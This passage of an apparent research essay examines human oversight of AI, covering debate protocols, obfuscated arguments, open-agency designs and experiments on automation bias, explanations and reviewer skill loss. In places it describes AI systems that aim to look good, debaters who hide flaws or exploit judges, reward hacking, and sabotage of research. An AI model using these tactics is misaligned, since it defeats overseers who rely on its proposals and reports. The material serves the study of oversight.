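| Accuracy (p) | Loss from a wrong proposal (L) | Average result without review | Average result with review, before its cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.450 | 0.605 | +0.155 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.890 | 0.841 | −0.049 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | −9.010 | −4.109 | +4.901 |

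When the system's accuracy improves from 95% to 99%, the same reviewer goes from useful to harmful, even if the review takes no time or money. There are fewer mistakes to catch and slightly more good proposals to block. This happens at about 98% accuracy, where right proposals outnumber wrong ones by 50 to 1.

With a loss of 1,000, review is worthwhile again. But the hospital would lose money on such decisions even with this reviewer, so it shouldn't use the system for them. Using the system would beat doing nothing only if the reviewer caught more than 91% of the wrong proposals, and a reviewer who catches fewer may only make a bad gamble look acceptable.

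If a reviewer rejects proposals at random, d equals f, and review helps only when the average proposal loses money. In that case the hospital should refuse them all. At 99% accuracy and a loss of 10, a useful reviewer must block wrong proposals at 9.9 times the rate of right ones, and at 99.9% accuracy the ratio rises to 99.9. The mistakes that remain at higher accuracy are also probably the hardest to see. A system that aims to look good makes this worse, because its bad proposals are the ones most likely to get past the reviewer.

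The hospital can't easily measure its own d. With one plan a year and 99% accuracy, it would see an average of one wrong plan a century. Experimenters can plant mistakes to measure d, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. The calculation also leaves out some benefits of review. Developers can use the reviewer's refusals to retrain the system, a blocked plan may come back improved, and a patient harmed by a purchase has someone to question.

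### Checking an answer one could not have found

Much therefore depends on d. Complexity theory, which classes problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives some reason to hope that d can be high even when the reviewer is much weaker than the system, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in turn fails 22 times before reaching 83, but checking that 83 and 97 are factors takes one multiplication. Computer scientists call the problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and those whose "yes" answers it can check quickly, given the right evidence, NP. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

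A checker can test some claims by asking questions, even when there is no short piece of evidence for them. Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind man, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

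Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in the 1980s. In these proofs, an honest prover can convince a verifier of a true claim, but even a prover with unlimited computing power has little chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on others' work, proved that a fast verifier can check answers this way for any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical number of steps.

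That result has limited use for purchasing. Shamir's method turns the claim into algebra, which requires stating the claim exactly, and nobody has stated exactly what makes a dialysis contract good. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) studies proof protocols between neural networks for tasks of this kind, where writing a specification for formal verification tools is impractical.

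### Debate

Debate is an attempt to get similar power from a judge who uses ordinary human judgement. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

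"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. The first recommends Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, including ones about beaches and weather, but the judge hears only the branch that the two sides think will decide the question.

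Counting primes shows why checking one branch can be enough. There are 168 prime numbers below 1,000. If a system claims there are 170, it must also say how many are in each half of the range, and if those two figures add up to 170, at least one is false. The opponent picks a false one, and the first system must split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the primes below a trillion, 40 rounds would be enough.

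Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect players, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE by debate, while a judge who only assesses answers directly can settle only questions in NP. They also ran a small trial in which the judge was an image classifier that could see six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Experiments with human judges came later. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only evidence can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

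Debate may also require the judge to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. One system writes down the result of every step in a calculation, the other points to a single alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s elementary logical steps, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. That is 41 bits for 200 billion steps, and most of those bits specify the location of the alleged error.

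The debates take place during training, and Irving and colleagues note that a trained system can give its answer without one. The purchasing manager might therefore never see an argument against her plan, and would be relying on the training to have made the system honest. She could ask for a debate over this plan if there was time before Friday.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters, unlike perfect ones, can't always find the error in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports tests of debate with people as the debaters and judges. They first closed several loopholes, such as dishonest debaters making ambiguous claims and choosing the convenient meaning later. To prevent this with AI debaters, they proposed saving a copy of the system when it makes a claim and letting the opponent question the copy, which has no record of the later debate.

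One problem remained, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. For example, quick tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and concludes that it has none at all. The opponent knows that one of these claims must be false but would have to factor the number to find out which, and dividing the range further doesn't help.

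A dishonest debater can also reverse the tactic by claiming that a sound proof contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one side calls reliable and the other calls flawed, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably learn to recognise the trick with RSA-2048. They found harder cases in arguments about physics questions involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. To build such an argument, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this claim implies the answer, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the argument for a wrong answer has about five false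 premises, and neither debater knows which they are.

The trouble comes partly from how experts know things. A physicist may be rightly 90% sure of an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years. Barnes and Christiano think such cases are much more common than cases where the physicist could write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. If they are right, the communication assumption can hold even when nobody is hiding anything. An honest system may be right that the dialysis contract is good and still be unable to win the debate about it.

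### Later repairs

Several later protocols try to deal with obfuscated arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. However, a system must write out its whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, it would have to write documentation that answers every plausible criticism of every part in advance.

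*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can settle what is left. The prover gains only if the estimate is wrong in the direction it named. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither system knows which, the estimator can give each a one-in-ten chance of being false, and the prover can't reliably pick one whose estimate is badly wrong.

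The guarantee's main condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. Suppose a drug works if most studies of it are favourable, and two-thirds are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the measure of instability, ρ, is 4. If 50 studies out of 99 are favourable, a single bad one can reverse the result and ρ is 50. An argument with 12 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 12. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

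The prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims, and each round can include only a few, because each additional subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by at least eight. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving added that the estimator must have all the knowledge the prover has. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to steer the argument to where the estimator can't defend itself. This could be a serious obstacle to using an old, trusted system to check a new one.

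An unstable argument loses even when it is correct, so the protocol stays safe but rejects some true conclusions. Barnes objected in the same discussion that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples because it excludes any argument in which errors can build up from step to step. Mathematical proofs are an obvious case, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending them to computer proof checkers. Irving agreed with Barnes that nobody yet knows how often the arguments people care about are stable.

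Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove two weaknesses of this protocol. The original guaranteed good results only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depended on what the prover did. In their version, the challenger can either show that the first system's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins outright, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If ρ is 4, the random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false subclaim whenever the main claim is false. Honesty is then the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other does.

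However, the chances multiply across levels. In a debate five levels deep with ρ = 4, the challenger has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 3,070 debates are enough for a 95% chance. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion branches in a full search with 99 subclaims at each level, but the judge must answer a small question at the end of each debate. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask humans for verdicts. Further progress would have to use some knowledge of how human judgements are structured.

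Debate therefore suits some parts of the hospital's plan better than others. The claim that a glove supplier is reliable might rest on hundreds of delivery records, and a few bad ones would not matter. The case for the five-year contract might be a chain of 12 forecasts that must all come true, and then debate would save no work compared with checking each forecast.

These theorems treat the person's answer to the last small question as correct. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if people always rated cheerful claims as probable, and Irving replied that systematic human error is a big issue that needs more work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists further conditions for relying on debate to stop an AI research system from sabotaging its company's work. Training must make the system good at debate, skill at debate must mean that it is mostly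 honest, and it must stay honest in use. Its work must also be of a kind where some errors are tolerable, and the hospital can tolerate a bad order of gloves much more easily than a bad five-year contract.

### Opaque parts in a structure people understand

In debate, people still have to follow at least a small part of the argument. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can control opaque components without following their reasoning. Engineers decide what task a component has, what information it receives, how much time and computing power it can use, and where its output goes. They can test it on that task and replace it if it fails. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler applies the idea to large decisions. Several AI systems propose plans, and others criticise them. People choose a plan, and then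 some systems carry out limited tasks while others monitor the results. He compares this to the way institutions get useful work from experts whom nobody fully understands.

The hospital could follow this advice by asking three vendors for plans, having the other two vendors' systems criticize each plan, and signing contracts for one year at a time. Nobody would have to read 4,000 pages. Shorter contracts also give the manager more results to judge by and limit the damage a mistake can do.

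Competing proposals help only if the comparison is sound. Suppose one proposal in 100 is bad but looks better than any good one. A hospital manager who asks for a single proposal gets a bad one 1% of the time, while a manager who asks for 100 and takes the best-looking gets a bad one 63% of the time. Independent critics could reverse this effect by exposing the bad proposal, but they would need to produce evidence the manager can use, which is the same problem that arises with the judge in a debate.

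Testing each component separately has a similar limit. A forecasting component may predict demand well and a negotiating component may get low prices, while together they leave the hospital dependent on one distant factory. Someone has to judge the whole system to catch this, but Christiano's failure story depends on interactions among systems that no person can work through. Drexler's approach makes the whole easier to judge by keeping tasks limited and the structure readable. It works less well if firms get better results by linking their systems more tightly, because competition then favours structures that nobody can understand as a whole.

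### How much of the decision is the person's

The share of decisions a person makes also depends on how the person and the machine are connected. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the machine as a program and the person as an oracle, an outside source of answers that the program can consult. A question to the person counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the machine doesn't count as one.

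By this standard the purchasing manager's signature is "trivial monitoring", because she is in the loop but can only stop the plan, not change it. If the system gave her five plans to choose from, it would be making one real query, at the end, which Chiodo and colleagues call "endpoint action". If it asked her early on whether to put price above security of supply, and later whether she would accept long contracts, that would be "involved interaction". They think this arrangement has the most potential, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and turns one large black box into several smaller ones. It is also practical, since twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million plans, and nobody could choose from a list that long.

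Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often person and machine take turns, the harder it becomes to tell whose choice caused a bad result. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable, which seems too strong. If the hospital kept a record of the session, it could rerun the program with one of the manager's answers changed and see whether the plan came out differently. This would become laborious when several answers interact, but that practical difficulty doesn't prove that responsibility must disappear.

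The classification also does not cover whether the person knows what to answer. The system might ask the manager to choose between two statistical weightings she has never heard of. Her choice would change the plan, so the question would count as a real query, but it would not be effective oversight. Chiodo and colleagues deal with this separately, in a list of failures that includes faulty machine components, rushed procedures, confusing displays, tired staff and unreasonable outside pressure. They argue that organisations often blame "human error" for failures caused by poor integration, as happened when two guns got through an automated security scanner at a sports stadium.

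All of these models take the goal as given, whether it is a profit, an avoided loss or a correct answer. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. The manager could stop choosing suppliers while the hospital's board still decided how much to spend and which patients to treat first. To stay in control in this sense, the board must be able to change its goals and see whether the hospital is meeting them. A five-year contract signed on trust makes the goals harder to change. If the purchasing system also prepares the board's figures, the board will find it harder to notice failures.

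## Experiments on people who review machine output

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how many wrong proposals the reviewer blocks, and how many right ones. These numbers can't be derived from theory, so researchers estimate them in experiments. In a typical experiment, a person looks at a case, such as a mammogram or a hotel review that may be fake, sees an AI system's suggestion and gives the final answer. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can compare the accuracy of the person alone, the system alone and the two together.

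### When a person and a machine beat either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These averages favor finding out whether the person or the system is better at a task and using only that one.

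That average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the system, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. Where the system alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One research team got both results with the same design. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system, which was right 73% of the time by itself. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the system, which was again right 73% of the time by itself.

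Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. With the hotel reviews, people changed four more answers per 100 from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The better the system, the more selectively a reviewer has to overrule it to improve the results. This is discouraging for the hospital's purchasing manager, because the systems in that scenario are better than their reviewers.

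A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops an error that would kill a patient, but the pooled figures can't show whether she does. The experiments also covered a narrow range of arrangements. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and systems together did slightly better than either alone, though this could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the system separate parts of the work in advance.

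The same three researchers have since automated their analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find papers on generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images), read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the studies never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but their result matches the earlier one, which makes a gross error less likely. Peer review takes time, so many of the systems tested are probably older than those now in use. As systems improve, people with AI will do worse than the AI alone on more tasks.

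Studies that divided the work between person and system had better results on both comparisons. This is only an association, since those studies may have differed in other ways. It suggests that the purchasing manager could decide how much to spend on reserve stocks and leave the forecasting to the system, instead of signing the finished plan.

### Doctors with a failing AI system

A human reviewer is useful mainly when a system that people have learned to trust begins to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated this in a trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system appeared to suggest an answer each time. The researchers told participants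 that it had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set the suggestions by hand. Nine of the first ten suggestions were right, then six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the pictures shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as a sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They would have scored 90% in the first block by accepting every suggestion. In the last block every suggestion was wrong, and they accepted 42% of them. In the three later blocks they beat the system but did worse than people who had not yet seen its advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

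Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the suggestion. This is a cognitive forcing technique, a step that makes people think for themselves before relying on the machine. The researchers expected it to help, but in the last block, the people who answered first got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. With 24 people in each group, some of that gap may be chance, but the trial gives no sign of the expected benefit.

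Participants who judged first stayed about as accurate in their initial answers throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. The researchers tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. That is sensible for a single disagreement. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, the system is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent, the doctor is wrong in six out of seven disagreements. But the frequency of disagreement could have revealed the malfunction, because such a doctor would disagree with the system on about a quarter of the cases in the first block and four-fifths in the last. A hospital's computer can count disagreements more easily than a doctor who is concentrating on the next patient. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers, who can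 track results across many patients, should share the job of detecting malfunctions.

The trial has several limitations. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could account for part of the decline. The mismatched pictures may also have confused people in the last block regardless of the advice. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Real faults may be subtler than a fall to 0%, or may come and go, which would make them harder to notice.

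Other studies have found the same automation bias in specialists. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which they said came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise helped a good deal, but not enough to make the experts safe reviewers. The problem also predates generative AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings that wrongly diagnosed an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these misdiagnoses, and 10% led to needless drug treatment.

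### Surrender to a chatbot

Doctors in these studies received advice whether they wanted it or not, but participants in the three main experiments of Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) could choose whether to consult a chatbot. They solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short rationale either way.

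The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it then gave wrong advice, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They also rated their confidence about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale than people without the chatbot did, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot was wrong on more of their puzzles.

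Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over a limited piece of work, such as a sum, and keeps control of the reasoning. The accuracy figures are solid because the puzzles that came with wrong advice were chosen at random, but they don't fully support the label. People without the chatbot already got 54% of the puzzles wrong, often because of the same tempting answer, so some who "followed" wrong advice would have made the mistake anyway. Wrong advice added about 14 percentage points of error. Since about half of the advice was right, people with the chatbot still did slightly better on average, getting around 51% of the puzzles right compared with 46% without it. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that it may be reasonable to consult a system that is usually right.

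In another experiment, a 30-second limit for each puzzle lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. A purchasing manager with a Friday deadline is under similar time pressure, though over a longer period.

Paying participants and giving them feedback helped them reject wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles that came with wrong advice, while people under the same conditions solved 64.2% of a puzzle set without the chatbot. Because the experiment introduced payment and feedback together, it can't show which mattered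 more.

It may have been the feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that people cannot adapt how they work with AI unless the set-up lets them learn. With one plan a year and five-year contracts, the manager gets little chance to learn this way. Payment for accuracy is not always enough either. "I don't know" is often the right response to 4,000 unread pages, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who get AI advice are less willing to say it, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy earns a reward.

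### When explanations help

Explanations are meant to help reviewers decide which suggestions to reject, but the pooled evidence on their effects is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and systems performed together. In the 2026 update, people improved more over working alone when the system gave explanations. Both results can be true, because explanations may simply persuade people to accept more suggestions. If the system is more accurate than they are, this raises their accuracy without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

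Tests with deliberately flawed systems show whether reviewers are judging the output or just being persuaded by it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports one such test by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

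Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a case closer to the manager's, where the person knows a fact that the system lacks. They asked 752 people to play hiring managers and predict whether each candidate should be hired. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI system both saw ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three, and the researchers told them that the system couldn't see it. Everyone made a decision before seeing the system's recommendation and could then change it. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a short version of the system's reasoning, and another saw a long version.

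People who saw reasoning agreed with the system more often. Once people had the extra fact, they agreed with the system 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. The extra fact improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people use less of what they knew. The effect is modest and may be smaller than it looks, because seeing the reasoning also modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when following the system was a good idea. Those groups therefore had less room to improve.

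Still, the result is a warning about explanations in general. The reasoning may have accurately described how the system weighed education and experience, but it could not include the information the system lacked, which was what participants needed to think about. A clear account of how the purchasing system chose a dialysis supplier would have the same gap if the manager had heard that the supplier was about to close its only factory. She would have to apply that knowledge to the plan herself while the account drew her attention elsewhere.

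The order in which people see things may matter as well. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when its recommendation came before their own judgement. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw the explanation first. According to the researchers, doctors normally use an explanation to check their thinking, whereas laypeople are more likely to adopt it as their own. This supports asking people to judge first, though an early opinion protects them only if they are willing to keep it. Everyone in the hiring experiment judged first and the reasoning still swayed them, and judging first brought no benefit in the heart-sound trial.

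Explanations are more useful when they point to something a reviewer can check with less effort than solving the whole problem. For example, a reviewer can test the claim that a program fails on a particular input by running it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Such criticism gives the reviewer a reason to examine a particular line, whereas a general account of why the program is good mostly encourages her to stop checking.

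### Whether reviewing wears away the reviewer's skill

All these experiments measured people over a short session, usually with the skill they already had. Bainbridge, the psychologist who called checking an automatic controller an impossible task, also described what happens over years. Operators keep their skill by using it, so automation takes away the practice they need, and a better machine leaves them less prepared for when it fails. She called it an irony of automation that operators lose this practice but are left with the rare and difficult cases, which need the most skill.

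In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies of lost skill, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among people who use automated systems. They also cite software developers' complaints that approving an agent's work is stultifying, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

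These findings differ in how relevant they are to oversight. Reduced brain connectivity while someone else writes the essay may only mean that the person had less to do, and it doesn't directly show whether they could spot an error a year later. The developers' complaints are good evidence of boredom but weaker evidence of lost ability. More direct evidence that people can lose skills, or fail to acquire them, when an AI system does the work comes from measuring their unaided performance after a period of AI use. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which reported that doctors who had used AI in endoscopy did worse without it afterwards. That study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the decline. For students, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time they spent on maths problems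 and the knowledge they retained. It contrasts this with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which saved time without that loss.

These studies don't establish that reviewing causes the loss of skill. A doctor who gives up a task entirely would presumably lose more skill than one who still reviews each case, but none of the studies compared the two. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, not yet measured, in which tired reviewers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training then produces more such plans. Each link is plausible, and the system would learn to exploit the reviewers' weakness even if nobody intended that. Showing that the loop exists would require following the same reviewers and the same system through several rounds of training.

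Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise as it goes. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the agents change again. The heart-sound trial gives some support to this doubt, since most participants did not notice within 40 cases that the system had changed.

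Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that don't depend on the reviewer staying alert. Organisations could have staff regularly do the work without AI, move them between tasks, and have someone re-examine past approvals. They could also plant known errors in the system's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues warn, though, that employers could use the counts to monitor and punish staff, and that reviewers may learn to hunt for planted errors instead of real ones. They also propose having people record their own judgement before they see the system's, a technique that failed in the heart-sound trial. It may still work for other tasks, but a hospital should test it before relying on it.

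### Judges who hear both sides

A debate between two AI systems is meant to give a weaker judge something easier to assess than the original question. In an early experiment in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Later experimenters got better results by changing what information the debaters had that the judge lacked.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Two copies of a language model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. A tool marked quotations that appeared in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which the researchers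 had assigned to argue for the right answer half the time. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with the single adviser and 60% with no help. The debate result is close to the 89% that people had scored in earlier work with the whole story in front of them.

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate in debates, because in debates the selection helped the side with the right answer more than the other. The purchasing system's 4,000 pages are like the single adviser's arguments, since the manager gets only one side and the vendor has a strong incentive to make it convincing.

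This success depended on the debaters having much more information than the judge, and on quotations that the judge could trust. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, the benefit shrinks. Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges in mathematics, coding and logic in 2024 and found weak or no gains from debate, according to Elasky and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate still helps. In their experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another copy of the model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with letting the proposer argue unopposed.

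Criticism helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, it raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong. The judges also checked less once they had a critic, and summarised its disagreement instead of verifying it, much as people do with a fluent explanation. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the pairings that benefited also involved the more capable models. But before relying on a critic, an organisation can test whether it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong.

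Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This may mean that these tasks rarely needed the later rounds, in which debaters are supposed to narrow a long dispute to a small question.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. The whole study had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic. The table compares their results with those from the story experiment. Guessing would give 50% throughout.

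| Experiment | Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People without the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models without the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People with little knowledge of the topic | 41% | 49% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | not tested | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 77% | 79% |

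In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the "no help" score comes from the answers that judges in the debate group gave before reading the debate. A separate group, which questioned a single adviser, began at 51%, so the adviser slightly lowered their accuracy. The debate group's accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount, but it started unusually low. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, and with groups of that size, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. Judges who had read a debate were also still wrong 42% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that debate can correct some false beliefs, but it doesn't justify letting one such judge approve a five-year contract.

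Accuracy rose further, to 65%, when groups of people read the debate and voted, with confident people's votes counting for more. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy. The minority of people who were very confident after a debate were right about three-quarters of the time. A hospital with several reviewers and enough time could act on confident, independent verdicts and send the remaining cases for further study.

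Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When several copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, outnumbered copies switched to the majority's verdict more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse happened on panels of different models. Replacing the manager with a panel of cheap AI judges would therefore need its own testing, and results from human judges can't substitute for that testing.

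Debate may matter more as a training method than as an aid to individual decisions. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues in which systems trained through debate exploited flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) less often than systems trained on an AI judge's ratings without debate. They also cite Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on math problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

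### Tasks that come with an answer key

An experimenter must know the right answer to score a reviewer, so somebody was competent to judge every case in these experiments, even if the reviewer was not. The judges in the story experiment lacked a text that they could have read in an hour. The radiologists usually rated the same kind of mammogram correctly when they weren't given bad advice. The reviewers lacked information, time or training. None of the experiments tested the hardest form of opacity, in which the machine's reasons depend on concepts that no human has.

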